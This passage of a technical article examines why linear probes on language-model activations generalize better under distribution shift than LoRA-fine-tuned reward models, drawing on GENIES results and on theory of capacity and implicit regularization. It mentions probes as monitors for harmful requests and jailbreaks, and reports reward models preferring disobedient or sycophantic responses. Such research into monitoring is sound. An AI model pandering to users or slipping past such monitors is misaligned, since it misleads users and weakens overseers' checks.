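# Do probes generalize better because they can fit less? Capacity and implicit regularization against the concept-direction explanation

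## The finding to be explained: probes that outlast fine-tuning when the data change

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer computes a list of several thousand numbers, called an activation. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on these activations without changing the model's weights. Most probes are linear. A linear probe multiplies each number in an activation h by a weight, adds up the products and a constant b, and outputs yes if the score, w · h + b, exceeds a threshold. The weights w define a direction in the space of possible activations, so the probe in effect measures how far an activation lies along that direction. Probes take little compute to train and run, and developers now use them widely to detect harmful requests, as Tsatsos notes in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language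 Models despite Rotation* (2026).

Developers can also turn a language model into a classifier by fine-tuning it. They replace the model's last layer, which normally scores every possible next token, with an output head that gives a single score. They then continue training, updating the model's own weights along with the head. Many fine-tuned classifiers are reward models, whose scores are used to tell which of two responses to an instruction is better. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, describe the standard design as a dedicated linear head over the model's hidden representations. This head has the same form as a linear probe, but fine-tuning also changes the representations it takes as input.

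Updating every weight of a large model takes a lot of compute and memory, so developers often use LoRA (low-rank adaptation) instead. LoRA keeps each chosen weight matrix W fixed and learns a correction BA, where B is tall and thin and A is short and wide. The layer then uses W + BA in place of W. The rank of the correction is the number of columns in B, which equals the number of rows in A. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-8 correction has 65,536 weights, compared with about 16.8 million in the full matrix.

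A fine-tuned classifier often beats a linear probe on data like the training data. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025), for example, a linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B detected invented content with an AUROC of 0.85, and a version trained together with LoRA reached 0.89. (AUROC is the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one; 0.5 is chance.) In some tests, however, the probe does better when the test examples differ in kind from the training examples. This is puzzling because a fine-tuned classifier has a linear readout and can also change the activations, so one would expect it to beat the probe.

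### Source, target and a two-number example

A classifier trains on one kind of example, called the source distribution, and researchers then measure how well it generalizes to a different kind, called the target distribution.

Suppose the task is to tell responses that follow an instruction from responses that don't, and every good response in the source data happens to be short. If the instruction is to name a country that borders Chile, the good response is "Peru" and the bad one is a paragraph about the Chilean coast. Suppose also that the activation is just two numbers. The first is +1 if the response follows the instruction and −1 if it doesn't; the second is +1 if the response is short and −1 if long. Good responses are then at (1, 1) and bad ones at (−1, −1).

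A probe with weights (1, 0), which uses only instruction-following, classifies every source example correctly, as does one with weights (0, 1), which uses only length. In a target distribution where the good responses are the long ones, good sits at (1, −1) and bad at (−1, 1), so the first probe is always right and the second always wrong. A third probe, with weights (1, 1), is also perfect on the source but gives every target response a score of zero. Difference-in-means, which subtracts the average bad activation from the average good one, yields this third direction. The source data alone don't determine which of the three to prefer, so the choice has to depend on something else in either the training method or the model's activations.

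Overfitting can mean two different failures, and only the second occurs here. Sample overfitting means doing worse on new examples from the source distribution than on the training examples, as when a classifier has memorized individual answers. Distribution overfitting means relying on a cue that holds throughout the source distribution but fails in the target. The length probe above has no sample overfitting, since it would be perfect on any number of new source examples. The dispute depends on capacity, which is how many different labellings of the data a training method can fit. Capacity is related to the number of weights but is not the same thing.

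### The GENIES study

The comparison comes from Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*. It is now a historical result, as its main model was LLaMA-30B, which Meta released in early 2023. The experiments ran the model at four-bit precision, which *GENIES* estimates probably lowered accuracy by about 5%. The comparison is worth describing in detail because it covers 69 source and target pairs, while a typical test of generalization covers only a handful.

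Each dataset consists of instructions with two responses, and the classifier has to pick the better one, so guessing gives an accuracy of 0.50. Training sets have about 650 examples. Clymer and colleagues sorted the shifts into two groups. The "extreme" shifts only make the target look very different from the source, for example by going from Python problems to questions on US history, from easy puzzles to hard ones, or from English to Spanish. The "probing" shifts (the name is unrelated to probes), 19 of the 69, each test whether the classifier has learned a particular wrong lesson. In one of them, every preferred source response is shorter than its rival and every preferred target response is longer, as in the two-number example above but with real text. In another, the instruction comes with an offer of $100 for disobeying it.

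Reward models fine-tuned with LoRA generalized well across many of the extreme shifts. One that had trained only on Python problems scored 0.84 on US history. However, results on the probing shifts suggest that the models had not learned to judge instruction-following in general. Models tuned on ordinary instructions often scored the disobedient response higher when the prompt offered a reward for it, and they scored accurate answers higher when the instruction asked for inaccurate ones. Over all the shifts, the fine-tuned model's accuracy averaged only 0.66, but it agreed on 70% of target examples with a far cruder rule, which picks the response to which the original language model assigns the higher probability per token. Clymer and colleagues call this rule the zero-shot policy and used it as their baseline.

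Their main measure is differential elicitation:

DE = (S − Z) / T

S is the accuracy on the target after training on the source, and Z is the accuracy of the zero-shot policy on the same target. T represents the best the model could do, measured as the accuracy of the best available method after training on target data, with giveaway cues removed where necessary. DE is therefore the accuracy a method adds to the zero-shot policy, as a share of T. Whenever the zero-shot policy is badly wrong, any method that is less wrong gets a high DE, even if its own accuracy is poor. For example, a model that trained on code and then faced science questions whose instructions ask for a wrong answer had S = 0.424, Z = 0.184 and T = 0.952. This gives a seemingly good DE of 25%, although an accuracy of 0.424 is worse than tossing a coin.

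Clymer and colleagues picked 15 of the 69 shifts for a benchmark, on which they compared LoRA with several methods that leave the model's weights unchanged. The central one is mass mean shift, their name for difference-in-means. It uses the outputs of attention heads, the components within each layer that move information between tokens, read at the last token of the response. The method trains a small logistic classifier on each head's output and keeps the 48 heads that best predict the source labels. For each of these heads, it computes a direction by subtracting the mean output on bad responses from the mean output on good ones, so the full probe has 48 directions. To judge a new pair of responses, it subtracts one response's activations from the other's, measures the cosine similarity between the result and the stored direction in each head, and averages over the 48 heads.

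LAT (Linear Artificial Tomography) also subtracts means, but on whole-layer activations from 16 layers, and Clymer and colleagues ran it with two prompts. CRA (Contrastive Representation Arithmetic), their own hybrid, adds a question after each response about whether it follows the instruction, and builds its direction from the differences between the versions answered "Yes" and "No". CCS (Contrast Consistent Search) uses the same pairs without labels and searches for a direction that classifies a statement and its negation oppositely. Prompt-tuning learns a short artificial input to place before the text.

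| Method | Average DE, 15 shifts | "In-distribution" accuracy | DE, extreme shifts | DE, probing shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass mean shift | 12% | 0.86 | 7% | 14% |
| LAT, first prompt | 9% | 0.84 | 1% | 13% |
| CRA | 9% | 0.85 | 3% | 10% |
| LAT, second prompt | 4% | 0.80 | −3% | 11% |
| CCS | 4% | 0.53 | −20% | 16% |
| LoRA | 4% | 0.94 | 7% | 9% |
| Zero-shot | 0% | 0.55 | 0% | 0% |
| "Random" | −1% | 0.50 | −24% | 8% |
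| Prompt-tuning | −1% | 0.84 | −6% | 9% |

A method that matched the model's full capability on all 15 shifts would have scored 48%. Mass mean shift achieved a quarter of the possible gain and LoRA a twelfth. The original finding is that LoRA, which learns best when it can train on the task in question, does much worse than mass mean shift, a simple subtraction of averages, when the data change.

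The table's "in-distribution" label can mislead because it suggests accuracy on fresh examples from the source. The paper describes the column as an average over the benchmark's target sets, which seems to mean that each method was trained on target data and then tested on more of it. On that reading, 0.94 against 0.86 shows that LoRA learns the target tasks better when trained on them. The comparison doesn't measure how well either method had learned the source, so it can't be used to assess sample overfitting. The appendix does report that LoRA training usually converged within 50 of its 100 steps and "then began overfitting", and that the experimenters kept the saved checkpoint with the lowest evaluation loss. It also gives LoRA's learning rate, batch size and number of steps but not its rank, which leaves its capacity unspecified.

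The paper never defines the "Random" row, but its accuracy of 0.50 and calibration error of 0.01 fit random guessing with a constant 50% confidence. (Calibration error compares a method's stated confidence with how often it is right.) The row is almost certainly not a random direction in activation space. This baseline scores 8% on the probing shifts, where LoRA scores 9%. CCS barely beats chance even in-distribution, yet it equals LoRA on the benchmark and has the highest score on the probing shifts, 16%. A method that has learned almost nothing can do well on these shifts because guessing is more accurate than following a cue that predicts the wrong answer.

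### How much of the gap is real

Clymer and colleagues chose the benchmark's 15 shifts from a set of 69 to be diverse and to be ones on which models "do not generalize well" after standard fine-tuning, which here means LoRA. This was a sensible way to build a hard benchmark, but it biases comparisons against LoRA. If two methods had the same average over all 69 shifts but did badly on different ones, a subset chosen because the first method did badly on it would make the second look better.

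The last two columns of the table most likely cover the full collection of 69 shifts. They cannot be averages over only the 15 benchmark shifts, because no weighted average of LoRA's 7% and 9% equals its 4% on the benchmark. If they do cover the full collection, LoRA and mass mean shift tie on the extreme shifts and differ only on the probing shifts, where mass mean shift has 14% and LoRA has 9%. Weighted by the number of shifts in each group, mass mean shift's average lead across all 69 would be between one and two points of DE, compared with eight on the benchmark.

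Mass mean shift's lead over LoRA is also narrow within the benchmark, because two of the 15 shifts account for nearly all of it. An appendix gives the DE of most methods on each shift, and without those two shifts, both methods have an average DE of 10%. LoRA is ahead on 8 of the 15, often by only a point or two. Over all 15, the appendix figures average 14.5% for mass mean shift and 8% for LoRA. These averages are somewhat above the headline numbers, and the paper does not explain the mismatch.

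The larger of the two gaps is on the shift from short to long preferred responses, where mass mean shift has a DE of 63%, LoRA has 0%, and a coin toss has 52%. These figures imply that LoRA picked the wrong response nearly every time, while mass mean shift picked the right one about 60% of the time. LoRA had therefore learned to prefer shorter responses, and its errors account for most of the gap. Mass mean shift did only a little better than the undecided (1, 1) probe of the toy example, so it had learned neither to prefer longer responses nor anything close to pure instruction-following.

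The other is the shift from general instructions and exam questions to a test of sycophancy, the habit of pandering to a user's opinions. Here mass mean shift succeeded, with an accuracy of roughly 0.74, while LoRA failed, with roughly 0.42. But LoRA's failure depended on its training data. After fine-tuning on visual-pattern puzzles (Raven matrices written out as text), it scored 0.94 on the same test.

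Clymer and colleagues also tried mixing a few target examples into the source data before fine-tuning with LoRA. For sycophancy, 6 target examples among the 650 were enough to raise accuracy greatly. For response length, however, the model still preferred short responses even when one training example in ten contradicted that rule. Its training loss fell to essentially zero, so it had fitted the contrary examples too. They guess that the model memorized those examples while still relying on length. They report no such test for mass mean shift, so we don't know whether a probe would have stopped relying on length with fewer contrary examples.

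Even mass mean shift, the best method, generalized badly in absolute terms. It was near or below chance on 6 of the 15 shifts, and the paper concludes that the direction it finds "often has little to do with instruction-following". According to the appendix figures, LoRA was near or below chance on 5 shifts (counting any DE no more than five points above a coin flip's), but its failures tended to be worse.

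Not all methods that leave the weights unchanged share the advantage. Prompt-tuning does no better than a coin flip on the GENIES benchmark. LAT loses its lead over LoRA, dropping from 9% to 4%, when the prompt used for mass mean shift is replaced with one that explicitly asks the model to consider how far the responder followed the instruction. By contrast, *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) found that on shifts such as English to other languages, probes that read the model's activations after a task-specific prompt generalized as well as or better than probes without one.

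More recent work also suggests that probes are not inherently robust. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) tested probes that grade language learners' proficiency from their writing. Agreement with the true grades fell by 37.9% on collections of texts that the probes had not trained on, and the paper attributes the drop to cues such as language and topic. Tsatsos's probes for harmful requests flagged between 29% and 42% of benign prompts that sound harmful, so they were partly detecting the appearance of harm. Both results show that a linear probe is capable of distribution overfitting, but neither contradicts GENIES, because neither compares probes with fine-tuned classifiers under the same shift.

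The remaining effect is modest and concentrated in shifts where a cue that helped in training becomes misleading. In those shifts, LoRA relied on the cue much more than the probe did. Such a small change of method could plausibly matter. Razin and colleagues, for example, compared two kinds of reward model that had the same data, loss function and underlying language model and differed only in how they computed the reward. The kind with a separate linear head generalized better.

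### The competing explanations

One explanation is that the probe generalizes better because it can fit less. Fine-tuning can change a model's activations to capture almost any regularity in 650 examples, including the quirks of their source, while a probe can only use a weighted sum of features the model already had. A probe with more weights than examples could in principle fit anything, so in that case the explanation relies on implicit regularization, the tendency of a training procedure to reach some solutions rather than others that fit equally well.

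The rival explanation attributes the probe's advantage to the language model rather than to the probe's small size. During its original training, the model may have learned to represent a concept such as truth or instruction-following along a single direction, called a concept direction, that it uses in many contexts. If so, a probe that finds this direction works on new kinds of data because the model still uses the direction there.

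The last explanation is that fine-tuning on a narrow source may distort features that would have worked well on the target. Training a probe avoids this because it leaves the model unchanged. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) reports a related effect, in which fine-tuning usually preserved the distinction a probe had detected but shifted the direction representing it enough to make the old probe unreliable.

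## The case that probes generalize because they can fit less

The capacity explanation applies a familiar idea from statistics, that a method able to fit many patterns will fit some that don't last. For probes and fine-tuned classifiers, the argument has four premises:

1. Fine-tuning can produce many classifiers that a linear probe cannot.
2. Some of these rely on cues that hold only in the source distribution.
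3. Training selects them because the cues lower the loss on source examples.
4. A linear probe can't use such cues, so it has to rely on features that also work in the target distribution.

In an online discussion of detectors for harmful requests, one commenter reported that a LoRA-based classifier did worse than a linear probe in a quick test. The commenter suspected that more expressive methods tend to overfit to the training distribution, but acknowledged that a better search over training settings might have changed the result. The commenter also noted that even a weakly regularized probe easily solves the task on its training set, so the probe did not obviously lack capacity.

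*Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) recommends controlling probe capacity when reporting transfer between datasets. Its probes judged answers to one set of maths problems after training on another. Good-or-bad judgments transferred fairly well, with F1 scores (a combined measure of misses and false alarms) of about 35–62%, but F1 fell to about 10–25% for ratings on a five-point scale. The recommendation is a precaution, because this comparison varied the labels but not the probes' capacity.

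A related hypothesis is that classifiers generalize better when they use fewer concepts, rather than when they can fit fewer functions. Experiments with probes restricted to a few interpretable features came out negative. In a comment on them, the interpretability researcher Sam Marks thought the hypothesis might have been true but found the conceptual arguments for it "somewhat weak".

### Fine-tuning as a larger probe

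The premise that fine-tuning can fit more is the easiest to defend, and Choi, Jung and Watanabe (2023), in *Understanding Probe Behaviors Through Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, give a precise way to state it. Take a network with L layers and cut it after layer i, where the activation is h. A linear probe computes

score = linear readout of h

Fine-tuning the layers above the cut computes

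score = linear readout of F(h)

where F stands for layers i + 1 to L. Nothing below the cut changes, so h is the same in both cases. Fine-tuning the later layers therefore amounts to training a large nonlinear probe on frozen activations. As the cut moves up, F contains fewer layers, and at the top of the network only the linear probe remains. As it moves down, the "probe" absorbs more of the model, until fine-tuning every layer makes the whole network a probe on its own input.

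Choi and colleagues compared linear probing with fine-tuning on XLS-R, a speech model with 24 layers and 300 million parameters, using tasks with 76 words and 99 phonemes. They estimated mutual information, which is how much the activation reduces uncertainty about the label. On average, neither method's estimate can exceed the true value, and a larger probe usually comes closer to it. The linear probe's estimate was always lower than the one from fine-tuning. This supports the claim that linear probes can fit less, but the experiment didn't test how well either method transferred to different data.

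In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tested a case between the two extremes by building detectors for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Detectors made by retraining only the model's final layer did better than linear probes. They outperformed separate classifiers a quarter of the model's size, whereas the probes only matched a classifier 2% of the model's size.

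Fine-tuning may also create features that the original model lacked, rather than only reweighting existing ones. Clymer and colleagues report evidence that fine-tuning built new circuits specific to some algorithmically simple tasks. It remains unclear whether the larger classifier uses this ability to exploit source-specific cues.

### Where the extra error arises

A classifier's error on the target is the sum of three terms:

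target error = training error + (fresh source error − training error) + (target error − fresh source error)

This is an identity because the intermediate quantities cancel. The first bracket is the sample gap, which grows with sample overfitting, and the second is the distribution gap, which grows with distribution overfitting.

The classical theorems about capacity concern the sample gap. In the simplest one, a training method chooses among N classifiers using n independent examples. With a probability of at least 95%, no classifier's fresh source error exceeds its training error by more than

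√((ln N + 3) / 2n)

With 650 examples, about the size of the GENIES training sets, this guarantees a sample gap under 10 percentage points only if N is at most about 22,000. Even if each of a linear probe's 4,096 weights could take only two values, there would be 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ possible classifiers. The guarantee would then be a gap of no more than 148 points, which is useless because the gap can't exceed 100. Counting classifiers this way therefore can't explain why the probe generalizes, let alone why LoRA does worse.

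A more basic limitation is that the theorem assumes fresh examples come from the same distribution as the training examples. It therefore doesn't bound the distribution gap, which is probably the source of LoRA's deficit. When trained directly on the benchmark's target tasks, LoRA learned them better than mass mean shift did (0.94 against 0.86). If the same holds for the source tasks, LoRA starts about 8 points ahead and can fall behind only if its distribution gap is larger.

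The response-length shift gives stronger evidence, because LoRA picked the wrong response there almost every time. A classifier that had only memorized its training examples would guess on new ones and be right about half the time. To be wrong almost every time, LoRA must have relied on a cue that reliably reverses between source and target.

Capacity does affect the distribution gap in one respect. Classifiers in the same family that fit the source data equally well differ in accuracy on the target, and adding classifiers to the family can widen this range of accuracies but never narrow it. A larger family therefore makes worse outcomes possible without making them likely, because the result depends on which classifier training selects. For a linear probe, the range may already run from always right to always wrong, as it did in the two-number example.

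The explanation therefore also has to assume that source-specific cues take more capacity to use than the concept does. A limit on capacity would then exclude the cues and leave the concept. In another online discussion, about training models to report honestly on their own thoughts, a commenter made nearly this argument but called it pure speculation. The commenter suggested that with fewer parameters available, a model may be more likely to learn to be honest than to learn heuristics, because honesty probably doesn't take many parameters to encode.

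### A cue that a linear probe can't use

The added premise holds when a cue combines features that are each uninformative alone. Suppose good responses in the source data are formal when the instruction is a question and casual when it is a command, and bad responses are the reverse. Let f be +1 for a formal response and −1 for a casual one, and let q be +1 for a question and −1 for a command. The product fq is then +1 for every good response and −1 for every bad one, although neither f nor q alone predicts whether a response is good.

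Suppose also that the activation contains f, q and a third number, i, which represents instruction-following and has the correct sign 90% of the time. A linear probe that used only f and q would compute

score = w₁f + w₂q + b

The good responses are at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the bad ones are at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The scores in each pair add up to 2b. To classify all four correctly, both good scores must be positive and both bad scores negative, so b would have to be both positive and negative.

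If the errors in i are independent of f and q, logistic regression and difference-in-means both give f and q zero weight, given enough data. The probe then relies on i alone and is 90% accurate on the source. A fine-tuned network can compute the product and reach 100%. Suppose that in the target distribution, a response's tone is unrelated to its quality. The probe is still 90% accurate there, but a network relying on the product drops to 50%. The capacity explanation is meant to account for this pattern, in which fine-tuning does better than the probe on the source and worse on the target.

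The example works only if the activation doesn't already contain the product. A language model might well represent whether a response's tone suits the instruction, and a linear probe could then use that feature directly. So what a linear probe can fit depends on what the model has already computed, not just on how many weights the probe has.

### A cue that one direction can carry

Response length is a different kind of cue, because a linear probe can use it as easily as a fine-tuned model can if the activation represents length along a single direction. A toy model in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) shows what determines whether a classifier relies on a cue it can use. Each example has a label y and a cue a, each either +1 or −1. The classifier's inputs are cy and sa, where c is the strength of the core feature and s is the strength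 of the spurious one.

Suppose that cue and label always agree in the source. Every training example then pushes the weights in the same direction, so gradient descent starting from zero ends with weights proportional to (c, s). Where the cue reverses, the score of a good example is proportional to

c² − s²

With c = 1 and s = 2, the score is −3 and the classifier is always wrong. With c = 2 and s = 1, the score is 3 and the classifier is always right. The classifier has two weights in both cases, and only the strength of each feature in the inputs changes.

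The paper also treats cues that sometimes disagree with the label. If a cue agrees with the label with probability p, its condition for the spurious feature to dominate is s(2p − 1) > c, and in its simulations the learned behaviour changes where this condition starts to hold. With one contrary example in ten, the cue has to be more than 1.25 times as strong as the core feature to dominate. If length was a strong enough feature, this fits the GENIES experiment in which LoRA kept preferring short responses even though one example in ten went against that preference.

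*Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) studies the same effect in probes trained on the representations of real networks. It analyzes the max-margin classifier, which separates two classes with the widest possible gap and tends to rely on the features along which the activations vary most. Whitening transforms the activations so that every direction has the same variance and no two are correlated. Applying it before fitting the probe can make the probe substantially more robust to spurious cues without changing its capacity. As long as the activations vary in every direction, each linear classifier on the whitened data corresponds to one on the original data, so the probe can fit exactly the same labellings.

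Other experiments count against the premise that a linear probe keeps only what transfers. As *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts, Levinstein and Herrmann showed that probes trained to detect true statements fail on simple changes such as negation. Marks and Tegmark took such failures as a sign that the probes may detect features that merely correlate with truth in the training data. Tsatsos compared probes for harmful requests with a classifier that sees only the prompt's text. On prompts that use alarming words innocently, the probes' AUROC was 0.15 to 0.20 higher than the classifier's. On a second set of prompts, the advantage was as small as 0.03 for some models, so those models' probes detected little beyond what the wording revealed.

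*False Sense of Security* (2025) varied the probe itself, again on malicious prompts. Every type of probe was 99.0% accurate on familiar data and fell to roughly 23–30% on cleaned versions of the datasets. On paraphrased prompts, a small nonlinear network reached 90.2%, compared with 82.7% for a linear classifier. The extra capacity helped a little, which is the opposite of what we would expect if probes generalized better because they can fit less.

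The capacity explanation works for combined cues but fails for length. This is a problem because the length shift accounts for the largest gap in GENIES. Both methods could have used length, but LoRA relied on it far more, so the difference must come from how each method weights the features available to it.

### Simplicity bias

Research on simplicity bias addresses this choice. Simplicity bias is the tendency of neural networks to learn simple functions when more complex ones would fit the data equally well. It can lead to shortcut learning, in which a network relies on a superficial cue. The term does not have a single precise definition. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) lists several ways researchers have formalized it, including by the position and size of a feature in an image.

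*Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) trained networks on collages that combined an MNIST image (a handwritten digit) with a CIFAR image (a photograph of an object). A standard network relied only on the digits, and its accuracy on the photographs was no better than the 10% expected from guessing. Changing the activation function, the nonlinear step inside each unit, made networks rely more on one half of the collage or the other.

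This is a problem for the capacity explanation. The networks could have learned to recognize the photographs, but they used the simpler cue. In such cases, the cue that fails on new data takes less capacity than the feature we want the network to learn, so a tighter limit on capacity would exclude the feature rather than the cue.

Simplicity bias can also help. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) added a spurious pixel to images of digits and compared SGD (stochastic gradient descent), the standard training procedure, with Muon, a newer one that learns different features at more even rates. SGD generalized better when the pixel was faint and the digit was the dominant feature, but Muon did better when the pixel was bright and SGD concentrated on it. The difference in generalization came from the training procedure and the pixel's brightness, and didn't require a difference in capacity.

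Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer a theory that covers both possibilities. They treat learning as compression, in which the total cost is the number of bits needed to describe a rule plus the number needed to describe the labels once the rule is known. Take the earlier example, and suppose that the rule based on i costs 20 bits and the rule based on fq costs 200 (the two costs are invented). A rule that is right 90% of the time leaves about 0.47 bits of uncertainty per label, while a perfect rule leaves none. For n examples, the totals are

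20 + 0.47n for i, and 200 for fq

With fewer than about 383 examples, a learner that minimizes the total penalty uses instruction-following and generalizes well. With more source data, the product has the lower total penalty, so the learner switches to that unreliable cue. Marty and colleagues describe such a regime, in which limiting the data acts as a form of regularization. They also describe the reverse, in which the shortcut has the lower penalty at first and more data drives the learner away from it. This requires the shortcut to make errors on the source data. In the GENIES length shift it makes none, so more source data of the same kind would not help.

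Another line of work suggests that probes would have an advantage even when both methods can use the cue. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) summarizes earlier experiments in which nonlinear models, particularly deeper ones, were more biased towards shortcuts. It also describes a theoretical analysis that contrasts them with unbiased linear models. Linear probes do favour high-variance features, so "unbiased" must have a narrow meaning here, but the contrast suggests a mechanism. Suppose an earlier layer multiplies the cue by g and the readout multiplies it by w, so that the score depends on gw. The gradient for each factor is proportional to the other factor, so a cue with an early lead grows at an increasing rate. A linear probe has only w, so the lead doesn't compound in this way. This could explain why LoRA relied on length so much more than the probe did, but the cause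 would be the depth of the trained network, not how many labellings it can fit.

Clymer and colleagues found only weak support for the premise that training selects cues because they lower the source loss. They tested it on the rule behind their zero-shot policy, which is right on 78% of source examples for the extreme shifts and 67% for the probing shifts. If LoRA learned this rule because it works on the source, LoRA's errors on the target should match the rule's errors most closely where the rule is most accurate on the source. The correlation between the rule's source accuracy and this match was only 0.2. They suggest that features common in the original training data may be more salient to the model whether or not they are useful on the source, though they consider their evidence for this weak.

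### Predictions

If capacity is what separates probes from fine-tuned classifiers, several things should follow:

- Restricting fine-tuning to a lower rank, fewer layers or fewer steps should improve its accuracy on the target even as its accuracy on the source falls. Replacing the linear probe with a larger nonlinear one should do the reverse.
- The fine-tuned classifier should be much better than the probe at fitting randomly assigned labels, and methods that fit random labels more easily should have larger distribution gaps.
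- The probe's advantage should be large for cues that require a combination of features and should disappear for cues that lie along one direction. The length result in GENIES already counts against this.
- Removing a combined cue from the source data should eliminate both the fine-tuned classifier's lead on the source and its deficit on the target, because the same cue causes both.
- Probes with equal capacity should generalize about equally well, whichever directions they use, provided that they fit the source equally well. If a probe confined to directions that the model uses for the concept does much better than one confined to the same number of arbitrary directions, capacity can't be the reason.

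## Implicit regularization: what restrains a probe with more weights than examples

The premise that a linear probe can fit less than a fine-tuned model needs qualifying. A probe that reads only f and q can't fit labels that depend on their product. But real activations contain thousands of other numbers, which let a probe fit almost any labels on its training examples by using accidental differences between the examples. LLaMA-30B, the main model in GENIES, has activations of 6,656 numbers (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, *LLaMA*, 2023). The GENIES training sets have about 650 examples, so a linear probe on one layer has about ten times as many weights as examples.

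### Why counting weights fails

Write the n training activations as the rows of a matrix X, and the labels as a list y of +1s and −1s. A probe whose scores equal the labels has to satisfy

Xw = y

If no row of X is a weighted sum of the other rows, this equation has a solution for every possible y. With 650 rows of 6,656 numbers each, that condition is easy to meet.

A theorem that Thomas Cover published in 1965 gives an exact count. Take n points in general position in d dimensions, which means that no d or fewer of them are linearly dependent. The number of labellings that a linear probe without a constant term can separate is

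2 × [C(n − 1, 0) + C(n − 1, 1) + … + C(n − 1, d − 1)]

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. If n is at most d, this comes to 2ⁿ, which is every labelling. If n is 2d, it is exactly half of them. A probe with 6,656 weights can therefore separate any labelling of 650 examples, and it could still separate half the labellings of 13,312. For 650 examples, 325 weights are enough to separate half.

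The probes in GENIES read more than one layer, but their widths support the same conclusion. In LLaMA-30B, mass mean shift reads 48 attention heads that output 128 numbers each, so it has 6,144 weights. LAT reads 16 layers and has 106,496 weights, about 17 times as many. With the same prompt, LAT did only somewhat worse on the benchmark than mass mean shift and still beat LoRA. The two probes differ in other ways too, so this isn't a clean test of width, but the extra weights didn't ruin LAT's generalization.

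If probes generalize better because they can fit less, that limit must therefore come from implicit regularization or an explicit penalty on the weights.

### Least squares finds the smallest weights that fit

The simplest case is least squares, which minimizes the average squared difference between scores and labels. Gradient descent starts from w = 0 and repeats the update

w ← w + (ε/n) Xᵀ(y − Xw)

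where ε is the step size. Every update is a weighted sum of the training activations, so w always is too.

Suppose training ends at a perfect fit w, and let v be any other perfect fit. Both give the same score to every training example, so the difference v − w is perpendicular to all the training activations. It is then also perpendicular to w, which is a sum of them. By Pythagoras's theorem,

|v|² = |w|² + |v − w|²

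so v is longer than w. Of all the perfect fits, gradient descent from zero finds the one with the smallest weights, called the minimum-norm solution. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, cite this as one of the few cases of implicit regularization that researchers already understood.

Suppose the only training example has activation (2, 1) and label 1. Any weights with 2w₁ + w₂ = 1 fit it, including (0.5, 0) and (0, 1). Gradient descent moves along (2, 1) and stops at (0.4, 0.2). Each feature's weight is proportional to its strength, as in the earlier model of a core feature and a spurious one.

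The minimum-norm solution limits what the probe responds to in the target data, because it gives no weight to directions perpendicular to every training activation. With 650 examples in 6,656 dimensions, there are at least 6,006 independent directions of this kind. A feature that is zero throughout the source data and appears only in the target therefore doesn't affect the probe's output. However, the minimum-norm solution doesn't limit what the probe can fit in training, so the probe still fits random labels as perfectly as real ones.

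### Logistic regression finds the widest margin

Many linear probes use logistic regression instead, which converts the score into a probability σ(score) = 1/(1 + e^(−score)) and penalizes low probabilities for the correct label. If a probe separates the training examples, doubling its weights raises the probability of every correct label and lowers the loss. No finite weights minimize the loss, so the weights keep growing during training and only their direction can converge.

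Soudry and colleagues proved which direction this is. If the training examples are separable and the step size is small enough, then after t steps

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t)

where the remainder ρ(t) grows much more slowly than log t. The vector ŵ is the shortest one for which yᵢ(ŵ · hᵢ) is at least 1 for every training activation hᵢ. Its direction is the max-margin direction, the one with the widest gap between the classes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the maximum margin as playing the role in separable classification that the minimum norm plays in regression.

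The result follows from how much each example contributes to the gradient. Once m, the example's score multiplied by its label, is large, that contribution is roughly e^(−m). Suppose m is 5 for one example and 10 for another. The first, which is closer to the boundary, contributes about 150 times as much. When the weights have doubled, m is 10 and 20, and the first contributes about 22,000 times as much. Eventually only the examples nearest the boundary matter, and w becomes a weighted sum of them.

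The probe converges to the max-margin direction extremely slowly. After t training steps, its distance from that direction is typically proportional to 1/log t, while the loss is proportional to 1/t. Halving the distance that remains after 1,000 steps would take about a million steps in total. In practice, training may stop well before the probe reaches the max-margin direction, so the probe's direction depends on when training ends.

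The theorem also implies that rising loss on held-out data does not prove a classifier is getting worse at classifying. As the weights grow, the loss on a misclassified held-out example keeps rising, even if the direction has settled and accuracy is constant. The same ambiguity could apply to the overfitting that Clymer and colleagues reported for LoRA, although the theorem covers only linear classifiers.

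The result is specific to gradient descent. Soudry and colleagues warn that adaptive optimizers such as Adam, which adjust the step size for each weight separately, change the implicit bias. If the probe has a constant term b, the solution minimizes |w|² + b² rather than |w|² alone. Many probes also have an explicit penalty. For example, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) used a fixed penalty of 10⁻³ on the squared weights in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. As such a penalty shrinks towards zero, the best direction again approaches the max-margin one.

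*On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) explains how this can account for generalization. Standard theorems bound a classifier's error by its margin rather than its number of weights, so a probe with a wide margin can generalize well even if it has more weights than there are examples. Such a bound can be useful where a bound based on counting classifiers was not, but it also covers only sample overfitting.

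### Stopping early acts like a penalty

Stopping training before the loss converges restrains a probe further. *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani, 2018) compares early stopping with ridge regression, which adds an explicit penalty λ|w|² to the average squared error, so that a larger λ gives smaller weights.

They studied gradient descent with infinitely small steps, so that the time t is the number of steps multiplied by the step size. The calculation is simple along the principal directions of the data, which are uncorrelated with one another. In a principal direction where the activations have variance s, let a be the weight that full least squares would give. The weight w starts at zero and grows at the rate

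dw/dt = s(a − w)

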